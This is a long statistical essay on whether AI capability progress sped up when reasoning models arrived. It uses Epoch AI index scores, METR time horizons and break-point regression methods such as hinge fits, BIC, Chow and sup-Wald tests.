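Stretching a scale also can't change the order of the models on it. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, o1 scored 5 points more than GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model released two months later, and o1 would stay ahead under any rescaling. The lead of the first reasoning models therefore doesn't depend on the unit, although it could depend on the mix of subjects. The choice of unit does affect how much faster reasoning models appear to have improved afterwards.

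A distortion in the scale would bend a trend at particular scores, whenever models reached them. Developers who trail the leaders would reach those scores later, so their trends would also bend later. If progress had sped up everywhere at once, all the trends would bend on the same date. This check works badly for reasoning models because trailing developers also adopted the technique later. On Epoch AI's list, the first reasoning models from DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic came out four to five months after OpenAI's.

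Forecasting doesn't require a natural unit. If a steeper line predicts later ECI scores better than the old line does, the change is real on that index, but it doesn't follow that AI in general is improving twice as fast. That claim would need evidence from other measures. The essay suggests economic ones, such as what customers will pay for a better model, because people care about those directly.

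### Which models to include

Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways for its April 2026 report, and its main conclusions held in all of them. Each has its own weakness:

- **Record-setting models.** This keeps small and cheap models out of the trend. But a model can become a record-setter through a lucky score, and a period without records adds no points. GPT-5 Pro counts as a record because it beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in its score.
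- **Named flagship releases.** These are the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants. An analyst can list them without knowing their scores, which avoids picking lucky ones. But companies decide which models get a new number, and some flagships are well behind the leader. Claude 2 scored nearly 7 points less than GPT-4, although it came out four months later.
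- **The best score on each day.** The line stays flat until a new record arrives, so a long wait counts as a long wait. But the height of this line depends partly on how often companies release models.
- **Daily interpolation.** This draws a straight line from each record to the next and takes a value for every day. A burst of releases then gets no extra weight, but the values between records are scores that no model had.

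The two daily methods also turn about a dozen models into hundreds of points. A test that treated those points as independent would make its results look far more certain than they are.

Straight lines fitted to the record-setters in Epoch AI's September 2026 table show how much the choice of series matters. The slopes are in points per year. The comparison leaves out a list of flagships because drawing one up would take more judgement.

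| Series | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-setting models | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| Best score on each day | 5.2 | 14.7 | 2.8 |
| Daily interpolation | 5.7 | 13.9 | 2.4 |
| Record-setting models without GPT-4 | 10.8 | 14.2 | 1.3 |

In the first three rows, reasoning models improved between two and three times as fast. The last row shows how much this result depends on one model. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024, and then by only 0.3 points. A single data point so far from the others strongly affects the slope. Daily interpolation doesn't solve the problem, because it fills the gap with almost a year of nearly flat scores.

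There is a good case for keeping GPT-4 in the series, because it was the best model for most of a year and leaving it out hides a real pause. But GPT-4 may itself have been a jump, in which case the flat year was partly a return to the older trend. Its score is also uncertain (90% interval 120.8 to 130.1). If the true score was 123, the non-reasoning slope would be 7.8 points a year instead of 6.4. Anyone who uses 6 points a year as the old rate should say that the figure depends on starting with GPT-4.

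A change in how often models are released causes a different error. Suppose a developer's best internal model improves steadily by 10 points a year. If the developer releases one model a year, the best public model is on average six months old, so it is on average 5 points behind the internal one. If it releases one every three months, the average gap is 1.25 points. Switching from yearly to quarterly releases would therefore lift the daily best public score by an average of 3.75 points above its old trend, with no change in the rate of progress. Interpolating between releases avoids this error, because all the releases still lie on one straight line.

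A list of record-setters also can't show a slowdown that is still going on. When Epoch AI downloaded its data on 1 September 2026, nobody had beaten Claude Fable 5's score for twelve weeks, and that score was 2.7 points below the trend line's value on that date. A gap of that length was not unusual, since the one after o1 lasted about fifteen weeks. But the fitted line would have stayed the same even if no new record had come for a year.

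Finally, some of the best models may be missing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns readers not to treat its list as complete. After its May 2026 update, the list still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

### Which date to give each model

Developers seldom publish the date they finished a model, so charts normally use release dates. Those can be ambiguous too. For example, Epoch AI's table gives the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo a release date of 25 January 2024. If scores rise 14 points a year, a three-month error in the date is equivalent to 3.5 points.

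If every developer waits equally long before releasing a model, the slope is still right and only the break date comes out late. A changing wait also distorts the slope. Suppose the wait shrinks from six months to one month over a year. The models released in that year then cover seventeen months of development, so a true rate of 14 points a year temporarily looks like a rate of about 20. Once the wait stops shrinking, the slope returns to 14, but the line stays 5.8 points higher than it would have been with a six-month wait.

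Release dates are the right choice for studying what the public can use. Finishing dates would be better for studying the pace of research, and an analyst who can't get them should at least look for signs that the wait between finishing and release has changed.

### When the test changes and the models don't

Changing a benchmark's tasks can change the scores of models that are themselves unchanged. In January, METR (2026) replaced its original tasks with a larger set called Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228, and remeasured 14 of its 33 models. The time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although METR hadn't added any new models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

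Mixing values from the original and new tasks would create a false jump. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of 114 minutes, and GPT-5, released two days later, had a horizon of 138 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose to 214 minutes on the new tasks, but METR didn't measure Claude Opus 4.1 again. A chart with the latest available figure for each model would therefore show the horizon nearly doubling in two days. A single conversion factor wouldn't fix this, because some models' horizons fell on the new tasks and others' rose. The analyst has to use one version of the tasks throughout, even if that means leaving out some models.

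Mistakes in the calculation can do similar damage. In March, METR (2026) corrected a penalty term in its curve fitting that had made every model's S-curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task for a strong model and at a shorter task for a weak one, so the mistake had raised the horizons of the best models and lowered those of the weakest. Correcting it cut recent values by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, and changed older ones less. An error that grows with capability changes the slope of the whole trend, which is harder to notice than a sudden step.

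The test harness, the software that connects a model to a task, can also create false jumps. It determines what the model sees, which tools it has and how much it can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules players must work out for themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for the same model on the same day of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

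The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but that explains little of the gap, since the model also scored 98.6% with the Provider Adapter on the highest setting. With reasoning switched off, the model scored 35.2% with the Standard harness and 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

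OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The same two memory features raised that model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

Many people compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a gain of 92 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the lower score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, the gain was still a large 55 points, but about two-fifths of the reported gain came from changing the harness.

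ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A trend should be measured under the same conditions throughout, but even a fixed harness may become less fair over time. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards that reasoning could lower newer models' scores more than older models' and flatten the trend.

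### When the test runs out of hard tasks

A benchmark near its ceiling can hide even a doubling of the slope. On the benchmark from the first table, a model at 150 on the index raises its score from 50% to 74% if it gains 7 points, and to 89% if it gains 14. For a model at 170, the same gains raise the score from 95.3% to 98.3% and 99.4%, respectively. On a test with 200 questions, progress at twice the speed would then add only about two more correct answers than progress at the original speed.

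METR's time horizon has no 100% ceiling, but it becomes very uncertain when a model solves most of the longest tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That is 3.7 doublings, or about sixteen months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. With an interval that wide, the model could be above or below the trend.

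Small choices can greatly change estimates of long time horizons. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours using all its tasks, and at about 7 hours using only the tasks it had kept private. Most of the difference came from a few public AI research tasks, on which the model did far better than its predecessor.

METR also tried changing the data so that the model solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. A model with these results would be strictly better, but its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

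Errors in the human times add to the problem. METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the longest tasks in the set, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40% in most versions of the calculation, but made little difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5. Adjustments like these would remove part of any recent acceleration, although METR found that reasonable alternatives generally stayed within its very wide intervals. METR (2026) had already warned in a January note that many people overstate the precision of its measurements.

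In its February progress report, METR (2026) considered even the larger task set nearly saturated, and since May it has warned on its chart that values above 16 hours are unreliable. An analyst can leave such values out or treat them as lower bounds. Giving them the same weight as earlier measurements makes the conclusion about whether the trend's slope has changed depend on the least reliable points.

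METR published another update in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models are still weaker at work that needs judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Harder tasks allow the scale to measure more capable models, but joining the new values to the old ones could produce an apparent slowdown that comes from the change in tasks rather than from the models.

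### A checklist for published charts

1. Read the vertical axis. If the claim is about a slope, see whether the bend survives on another reasonable scale.
2. Find out whether the analyst chose the scale and the models before seeing the newest scores.
3. Count the models on each side of the break, ignoring any daily values between them. Remove the first and last model in turn and see how far each slope moves.
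4. Look for long gaps between records, bursts of releases and important models with no score.
5. Check what the dates mean, and whether developers have started releasing models sooner or later after finishing them.
6. Make sure that all the scores come from the same tasks, scoring rule, calculation, harness and reasoning setting.
7. If the test changed, look for models measured on both versions. If their scores moved by different amounts, don't join the two series.
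8. See how close the newest scores are to the limit of the test, and how wide their intervals are compared with the change that the chart is supposed to show.

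## Fitting a jump, a steeper slope and both to the same record

An analyst with a clean series can estimate a jump and a change of slope together, in one equation:

y = a + bt + d × (1 if t is at or after T) + g × (t − T if positive)

This is the earlier equation for a jump and a slope change together, except that d is now the size of the jump, in points, and g is the extra slope, in points per year. As before, b is the old slope and T is the break date, so the slope after the break is b + g. Once the analyst has supplied T, they can find the other four numbers directly by least squares.

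Leaving both d and g out of the equation gives a single line. Leaving out only g gives a jump between two parallel lines, and leaving out only d gives a hinge fit. The BIC can then show whether the extra terms are worth including.

### The same equation in public health and economics

Public health researchers use this regression to study policies they can't test in a randomised trial, and they call the method interrupted time series analysis. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, one of many works that describe the method, extends the line from before the policy to show what would have happened without it, and treats d and g as the later line's departure from that extension.

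Sicily banned smoking in indoor public places in January 2005. *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses* (Wang, Nonzee and colleagues, 2024) fits the regression to the island's monthly rates of acute coronary episodes, with 36 months before the ban and 22 after it. The rate dropped by 0.25 per 1,000 when the ban began, with a standard error (the typical size of an estimate's error) of 0.08. The slope changed by only 0.001 a month, with a standard error of 0.005. The fit therefore shows a downward jump with no detectable change in slope.

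In economics, Perron (1989) used the same shapes in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*. His model A changes only the level, model B changes only the slope (the hinge fit), and model C changes both. He treated the crash of 1929 as a sudden fall in the level of most American economic series, and the slowdown after the 1973 oil shock as a change in the slope of output. *Unit Roots and Structural Breaks* (Byrne and Perman, 2006) gives the three equations.

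The letters are not standard. *Unit Root Tests with a Breakpoint*, from the manual for the statistics package EViews, uses B for a change in both level and slope and C for a change in slope alone. It also dates a break to the first observation of the new period, while much of the literature uses the last observation of the old one. The difference hardly matters with monthly data, but it would move a break at the first reasoning models by twelve weeks, because the previous record-setting model came out that much earlier.

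The two changes can also have opposite signs. Ben-David and Papell (1994), in *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, found that long periods of steady growth usually ended with a sharp drop in GDP (a negative d). Most countries then grew at roughly double their old rate (a positive g) for decades, even after passing their original path.

Sometimes knowledge from outside the data rules out one of the terms. *A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* (2019) uses a hinge because a sudden jump in the gas's concentration would be unrealistic. In temperature records, by contrast, a new thermometer may shift every later reading without altering the trend. *Changepoint Detection* (2021) fitted jumps on a common slope to the long temperature record for central England and found one jump, in 1988, although a version in which the slope could also change had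 a better BIC.

Nothing comparable rules out either term for AI, so an analyst has to fit both.

### Eighteen record-setting models

Epoch AI's September 2026 table has 18 models that set an overall record, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Five came out before the first reasoning models, and the other thirteen are reasoning models. The fits below use 12 September 2024 as T, except for one hinge whose date was chosen by computer. RSS is the sum of squared residuals, and slopes are in points per year.

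| Fit to all 18 models | Slope before | Jump | Slope after | RSS | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 13.6 | none | 13.6 | 167 | 45.8 |
| Jump only | 11.4 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 133 | 44.6 |
| Hinge on 12 September 2024 | 7.4 | none | 16.8 | 91 | 37.9 |
| Hinge with a free date | 0.7 or less | none | 15.8 | 31 | 21.3 |
| Jump and slope change | 2.3 | 8.1 | 14.2 | 19 | 12.8 |

The model in the last row is clearly the best by BIC. In that fit, the old trend reaches 129.2 on the break date, the new one starts at 137.3, and progress afterwards is about six times as fast.

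The old slope of 2.3 points a year is much lower than the 6 that Epoch AI gives for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's line continues to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The old trend in this series ends with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, because no later non-reasoning model beat every earlier model.

It is easy to enter the slope term wrongly by multiplying g by t instead of by t − T. The fitted lines are the same, but the coefficient on the 0-or-1 variable then measures the distance between the two lines at time zero rather than the jump, as Wang and colleagues show. With time counted from GPT-4's release, that coefficient would be −9.7, and a careless reader would report a 9.7-point fall where the fit has an 8.1-point rise. *Design and statistical analysis reporting among interrupted time series studies* surveyed 153 studies of drug use and found this mistake in 15.

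### How one model decides the answer

Without GPT-4, the same regressions give a different answer:

| Fit to 17 models, without GPT-4 | Slope before | Jump | Slope after | RSS | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 15.8 | none | 15.8 | 30.9 | 15.8 |
| Jump only | 14.1 | 3.7 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 6.5 |
| Hinge on 12 September 2024 | 21.6 | none | 14.6 | 21.1 | 12.1 |
| Hinge with a free date | 19.8 | none | 14.0 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
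| Jump and slope change | 11.5 | 4.7 | 14.2 | 14.7 | 8.9 |

With one model removed from the data, the preferred fit is a jump of 3.7 points on an unchanged slope of about 14 points a year. Taken at face value, the BIC favored a jump with a slope change over a jump alone by about 8 million to 1 before the removal, and it favors the jump alone by about 3 to 1 afterward. The BIC values themselves can't be compared between the two tables, because the tables use different data.

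The reason is how far GPT-4 lies from the other early models. The variance of a fitted slope is

σ² / Σ(t − t̄)²

where σ² is the variance of the residuals and t̄ the average date of the points. A slope is therefore more precise when its points are spread out over time. GPT-4's own squared distance makes up 76% of the sum for the five early models. The other four came out within 16 weeks of each other, so dropping GPT-4 makes the sum about 20 times smaller, and for the same scatter the old slope becomes about 4.5 times less certain.

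The scores of those four models rose quickly, from 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a rate of 11.5 points a year. The four scores lie almost exactly on a line. Extending that line back to March 2023 gives 115.4 for GPT-4, but it scored 126.2.

But a slope measured over 16 weeks is very uncertain. With GPT-4 excluded, the estimated slope change is 2.7 points a year, with a 95% interval from −7.5 to 12.9, which includes both no change and nearly a doubling. The jump-only fit has the better BIC because adding a slope change improves the fit too little to offset the penalty for the extra term, which is far from evidence that the slope stayed the same.

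An error in GPT-4's score could greatly alter the estimated size of the slope change, but it can't account for the whole change. If the score were 120.8, the lower end of its 90% interval, the old slope would be 6.9 points a year, and a jump with a slope change would still have the better BIC, by about 20. Replacing the March version of GPT-4 with the June 2023 version, which scored 121.9, gives an old slope of 7.6 and a jump of 6.1, and the fit with both changes again has the better BIC, by about 14.

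The interpretation of GPT-4 does matter. A jump on a constant slope of 14 would put it at about 112, so anyone who prefers that account has to treat GPT-4 as an exceptional advance, nearly 14 points ahead of the trend. This has some support, since no later model has led the index for as long, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Alternatively, the slow year after GPT-4 may have been typical of progress at the time, and the slope then changed. Five models are too few to settle this, so it makes sense to look further back.

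### What older models can and cannot add

Epoch AI's standard index leaves out models from before 2023 because they have few benchmark scores. For its December 2025 analysis, Epoch AI relaxed its rules and scored some of them. Four of these early language models set records: DeepMind's Gopher, Google's GLaM, Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG, and finally OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which came out in March 2022.

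After adding these four models to the 18, GPT-4 barely affects the old slope, which is 8.03 points a year with GPT-4 and 8.01 without. This is because GPT-4 now lies near the middle of the early period instead of at its far end. With all 22 models, the BIC is 64.8 for one line, 61.1 for a jump alone, 54.5 for a hinge on 12 September 2024 and 52.3 for a jump with a slope change. This last fit is the best, with a jump of 5.0 points and a slope that rises from 8.0 to 14.2 points a year.

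The older data strengthen the case for a change of slope and weaken the case for a jump alongside it. With those data included, a jump alone scores nearly 9 worse than the best fit, while a hinge scores only about 2 worse.

These four scores are poor measurements, though, with 90% intervals between 18 and 33 points wide. They also rise by 14.6 points in 14 weeks, from 104.0 for Gopher to 118.6 for GPT-3.5, which is faster than any plausible steady rate of progress. The regression treats them as just as reliable as the recent scores, although the early models are about 4 points from their line on average and the reasoning models are about 1 point from theirs.

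To overturn the result, all four scores would have to be about 14 points too high, which would make the old slope equal the new one. The scores could share an error because the same few old benchmarks determine them all, but 14 points would be a large one.

Older data also can't show what happened just before the break. A slope of 8 points a year from late 2021 to mid-2024 is an average, and progress may already have been faster in the spring of 2024. The four models from that period are some evidence that it was. More models from 2021 would make the average more precise, but they wouldn't show whether progress had already sped up.

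Finally, this series mixes scores from two versions of the index, which differ by more than a point for o3-pro. Epoch AI also mixed versions in its April 2026 report, but only by adding GPT-3.5 to the current scores.

### What a hinge fit does with a jump

A hinge can fit a jump only as a steeper slope. In the earlier made-up example, the trend is 7 points a year, with a jump of 5 points and no change of slope. Suppose models come out evenly over time, with scores covering the two years before the jump and the year after it. The best-fitting hinge bends six months before the jump, where its slope rises from 7 to 11.4 points a year. The fit therefore shows progress becoming more than 60% faster, although the slope never changed and nothing happened at the date of the bend.

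Let J be the size of the jump, p the number of years of data after it, and q the number before it. If p is smaller than q and the scores are evenly spaced and free of noise, the best hinge bends p/2 years too early, and its new slope is too steep by 8J/(9p). The false acceleration is therefore largest soon after a jump, when people are most eager for an answer.

If q is smaller than p, the fitted hinge bends q/2 years too late and shows a slowdown. This happened in the table without GPT-4. The series has 196 days before the break and 635 after it, so the formula predicts a bend 98 days late. The fitted bend was 96 days late, on 17 December 2024, with a slope of 19.8 before it and 14.0 after it. An analyst who fitted only a hinge to those 17 models would have concluded that progress slowed by almost a third just as reasoning models arrived.

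With GPT-4 included, the hinge fits equally well with a bend anywhere between 14 March 2023 and 29 February 2024. GPT-4 is the only point on the short first line, so the line can always pass exactly through it. If the bend came before mid-February 2024, that line would slope downwards. We therefore can't use the hinge to date the change more precisely within this range, but even 29 February 2024 is more than six months before the first reasoning model.

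### Epoch AI's hinge fit of December 2025

The same problem affects the best-known estimate of the acceleration. Epoch AI fitted a hinge to 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to November 2025, trying 5,000 possible break dates. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. Resampling gave 90% intervals of 6 to 11 for the old slope and 13 to 18 for the new one.

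Epoch AI also compared the hinge with a single line using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds 2 per parameter where the BIC adds ln(n). The AIC was 48.8 for the single line and 43.6 for the hinge, which Epoch AI converts into an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of the hinge. The hinge scores better than the single line on both criteria, but neither comparison includes a jump.

Epoch AI published its scores, so anyone can add one. The table uses the same 17 models and again sets T to 12 September 2024, except in the row for Epoch AI's own hinge.

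| Fit to Epoch AI's 17 models | Slope before | Jump | Slope after | RSS | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 10.9 | none | 10.9 | 237 | 50.4 |
| Jump only | 8.8 | 7.1 | 8.8 | 161 | 46.7 |
| Hinge on 12 September 2024 | 9.1 | none | 16.8 | 159 | 46.5 |
| Epoch AI's hinge, 8 April 2024 | 8.3 | none | 15.5 | 138 | 47.0 |
| Jump and slope change | 8.3 | 4.7 | 13.5 | 133 | 46.3 |

Every fit with a break beats the single line, but the BIC hardly distinguishes between those fits. At the end of 2025, these scores were about as consistent with a single 7-point jump and no acceleration as with a near doubling of the rate of progress. The data show a change, but in the full regression the 95% intervals for the jump and the slope change both include zero, so it isn't clear which of the two occurred.

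A jump alone would also have produced much of what Epoch AI found with its hinge. If the true scores had followed the jump-only row exactly, on the same release dates, a hinge fitted to them would bend around 12 January 2024, eight months before the jump, and its slope would rise from 8.8 to 13.6 points a year. Epoch AI found a later bend, in April, and a larger rise, so a jump alone doesn't fully explain its result. But because a fitted hinge can bend months before a jump, the change may still have come in September.

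For the same reason, Epoch AI's interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio is narrower than it should be. It shows how much the ratio could vary if the trend was a hinge. The jump-only model has a ratio of 1, which is outside the interval, and fits the data about as well as the hinge does.

One score in this series probably has the wrong date. The December data list Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 points with a release date in May 2024. In the September 2026 table, the May 2024 version scored 127.2 and a September 2024 version scored 132.7. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces Gemini 1.5 Pro as the last record before the reasoning models, the BIC is 46.5 for a jump alone, 47.0 for a hinge on 12 September and 45.6 for both. This shifts the comparison slightly towards a jump with a slope change, but the differences are still too small to decide between the three fits.

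Adding scores from newer models helped more. The series above covers 14 months after the first reasoning models, and the September 2026 table covers 21. In the longer record, the slope after the break is 14.2 points a year, with a standard error of about 0.6, which is hard to reconcile with a return to 8 or 9 points a year. Epoch AI also found both a jump and a faster trend in its April 2026 report, which used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

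### Why the errors are larger than the regression says

In the fit to all 18 models, the ordinary 95% interval for the jump is 5.7 to 10.5 points. It assumes that the equation has the right shape and that the errors are independent and have equal variance. These assumptions matter, because dropping one model lowered the estimate to 4.7 points, which is outside the interval.

The most obvious limit is the number of points. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* gives a minimum of two measurements on each side of the break, since a single point can't determine a slope. A line fitted to exactly two points passes through both, leaving no residuals to judge its accuracy by. The AI series has five points before the break, but four are so close together that they act almost like a single measurement of the level in spring 2024.

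The scores are also estimates. The 90% interval for GPT-4 is 9.3 points wide, and the one for o1 is 2.8. The two models that anchor the scale have no interval. A careful analyst would repeat the regression on many plausible versions of the full set of scores. Drawing each model's score separately from its published interval would miss the errors that models share.

Those shared errors are the most serious, because all the scores come from one calculation and many of the same benchmarks. If the mix of benchmarks raised every reasoning model's score by 3 points compared with earlier models, the regression would show a false 3-point jump. Having a hundred reasoning models instead of thirteen wouldn't help, because averaging can't remove an error they all share.

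Including only record-setting models also makes the errors in their scores correlated. Each model has to beat the one before, so after a lucky score, the next model enters the series only if it is a real improvement or also gets lucky.

Researchers with regularly spaced data often model the link between successive errors. *Effect estimates can be accurately calculated with data digitally extracted* uses the most common model, in which each error is a fraction ρ of the previous error plus new random noise. This model assumes equal gaps between measurements, but the gaps between these record-setters range from 16 to 352 days. The same ρ would have to describe the link between errors about two weeks apart and errors almost a year apart.

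Leaving a jump out of the fit can also make errors look correlated when they are not. *Structural Change in (Economic) Time Series* (2017) shows this with the yearly flow of the Nile, which dropped around 1898. When the fit assumed a constant level, neighbouring years appeared to be correlated, with a coefficient of 0.51, but once it included the drop, there was no dependence left to model. For the 17 AI models without GPT-4, the correlation between neighbouring residuals similarly falls from about 0.36 around a single line to about 0.04 once the fit includes a jump. This is some support for a jump, although a correlation from 17 points is very uncertain.

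The equation also assumes that the whole jump arrives on one day. Byrne and Perman describe an alternative in which the level approaches its new value gradually, which might suit reasoning models better. From o1-mini to o1, the record rose by 6.0 points in 96 days, compared with the 3.7 that the later slope would give, so part of the jump may have come with the second release. But this alternative adds a parameter for the speed of the approach, which is hard to estimate because only one model set a record in the six months after o1-mini.

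## Testing for a break when its date is unknown

Most of the fits above put the break on 12 September 2024 because OpenAI released the first reasoning models that day. Without an outside event to set the date, an analyst has to search the scores for it, which raises the chance of finding a break whether or not one exists.

### The Chow test for a known date

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a known date in 1960. It compares one line through all the data with two separate lines, one on each side of the date. The formula, as Zivot (2003) gives it in *Lectures on Structural Change*, is:

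F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / k] / [RSS₂ / (n − 2k)]

RSS₁ is the sum of squared residuals for the single line, and RSS₂ is the sum for the two lines together. There are n points, and each line has k coefficients (two for a straight line). The top of the fraction is the improvement in fit per extra coefficient, and the bottom is the remaining noise. F is usually around 1 when there is no break.

For Epoch AI's 17 record-setting models of December 2025, RSS is 237 with one line and 133 with separate lines before and after 12 September 2024. This gives an F of 5.1, above the ordinary 5% threshold of 3.8. A series without a break would produce an F this large only about 2% of the time. The test therefore finds a break, but the cause could be a jump, a slope change or both.

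### Picking the best-looking date

The next table repeats the test on the same 17 models with other dates. Each row starts the second line at a different model.

| Second line starts with | Release date | F |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 3.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 May 2024 | 5.5 |
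| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 5.1 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 April 2025 | 2.6 |

The first seven dates all pass the ordinary threshold, though GPT-4's barely does. An analyst could pick any of them, find an event from that month to explain it, and report a significant break.

The usual 5% significance threshold assumes a single test. If ten dates gave ten independent tests, about 40% of series with no break would appear to have one on at least one date. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so each extra date adds less to the risk of a false positive than an independent test would, but a long series has many dates to try.

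In 1960 Richard Quandt proposed using the largest F over all the candidate dates. Judging whether that F is large enough to indicate a break requires knowing how the maximum behaves when there is no break. The usual theory fails here because a series without a break has no break date to estimate. According to Zivot, Kim and Siegmund worked out the maximum's behavior for simple linear regression in 1989. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) then gave results for a wide class of models, with a table of thresholds. Andrews's test is called sup-Wald because it uses the supremum, or maximum, of the Wald statistic, which in the simplest case equals k times F. He recommended leaving out dates in the first and last 15% of the data, where one of the two lines would have too few points.

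The correction raises the 5% threshold from 3.84 to 8.68 for one coefficient and from 5.99 to 11.72 for two (Andrews 2003, revised table). By the same theory, someone who tests one coefficient, picks the date with the strongest evidence of a break and keeps the threshold of 3.84 will find a break in roughly 40% of long series that have none.

Doubling the values of F in the table gives 22.4 for Claude 3 Opus, where the search peaks. This is well above the threshold of 11.72. The doubled value for 12 September 2024 is 10.2, so the break at that date would no longer be significant if a search had picked it.

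That break makes no sense as a description of AI progress, because the second line starts about 14 points below the end of the first and a record can't fall. The slopes on either side are almost equal, at 14.6 and 16.0 points a year. The four very uncertain scores from before GPT-4 tilted the first line steeply upwards. The test correctly rejects a single line with even noise around it, but for a reason unrelated to reasoning models. A hinge fit would have avoided this mistake because it doesn't allow jumps.

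### Getting the threshold by simulation

Andrews's thresholds are poorly suited to this problem because they are meant for long series and assume that the explanatory variables keep the same average and spread throughout, which is false when one of those variables is time. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, warns that the test finds far too many breaks in small samples. In his example, which uses about 200 quarters of US GDP and tests seven coefficients, the largest statistic was 27. The standard theory gave a p-value of 0.008, but Hansen's simulation gave 0.106.

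His method, the fixed-regressor bootstrap, works for a trend line as follows:

1. Fit one line to all the scores.
2. List every date that leaves at least 15% of the models on each side. With 17 models, that means at least three, so there are 12 dates.
3. Fit separate lines on either side of each date, calculate F and keep the largest value. (Hansen prefers the full Wald statistic, which allows for uneven noise.)
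4. Save each model's residual from the best of these two-line fits.
5. Invent a new series with the same release dates. For each model, draw a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the size of its residual.
6. Run steps 1 to 3 on the invented series and keep its largest F.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 at least 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of invented series whose largest F is at least as large as the real one.

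There is no need to include a trend in the invented scores, because both fits would absorb it. Keeping the real release dates accounts for the uneven gaps between models. But the method requires independent errors, and the scores of record-setting models share some errors.

A cruder correction, which needs no simulation, is to multiply the best date's ordinary p-value by the number of dates tried. With 12 dates, this raises the p-value for Claude 3 Opus from 0.0015 to 0.018. If 12 September had been the best date, its p-value would have risen from 0.023 to 0.28.

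Other ways of combining the test statistics from different dates can give different answers. The manual page for Stata's *estat sbsingle* includes a test for a break in a model of US interest rates. Using the largest statistic across all dates gives a p-value of 0.044, while using the average gives 0.147. Averages work best for detecting small changes, so the analyst should choose a version before seeing the results.

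### Several breaks at once

Trying every pair of dates is still quick with two breaks, but the number of combinations grows so fast that the search becomes slow with three or more. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron found a faster method. It first fits a line to every possible run of consecutive points and stores the sum of squared residuals for each. It then builds the best fit with two breaks from the best fits with one break, the best with three from the best with two, and so on. With 17 models and at least three in each run, the first step takes only 120 regressions.

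Hansen also describes a sequential version. The analyst finds the best single break, splits the data there and tests each part for another break. If one has a break, the analyst needs to re-estimate the first date, because the original estimate allowed for only one break.

On the 17 models, the best fit with two breaks has a BIC of 30.5, compared with 41.9 for the best fit with one break and 50.4 for a single line. The two-break fit has slopes of 45 points a year for the four oldest models, 1.7 for the next four, and 14.0 from Gemini 1.5 Pro onwards, where the line also jumps by about 5 points. The first slope comes from poor measurements. The second break falls in late May 2024 and depends on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the one model that probably has the wrong date. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces it, the last line starts with o1-mini on 12 September instead.

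This fit uses eight parameters (three levels, three slopes and two dates) for 17 models. Correcting one entry in the data moves a break by almost four months, so a BIC improvement of more than 11 points is less conclusive than it looks.

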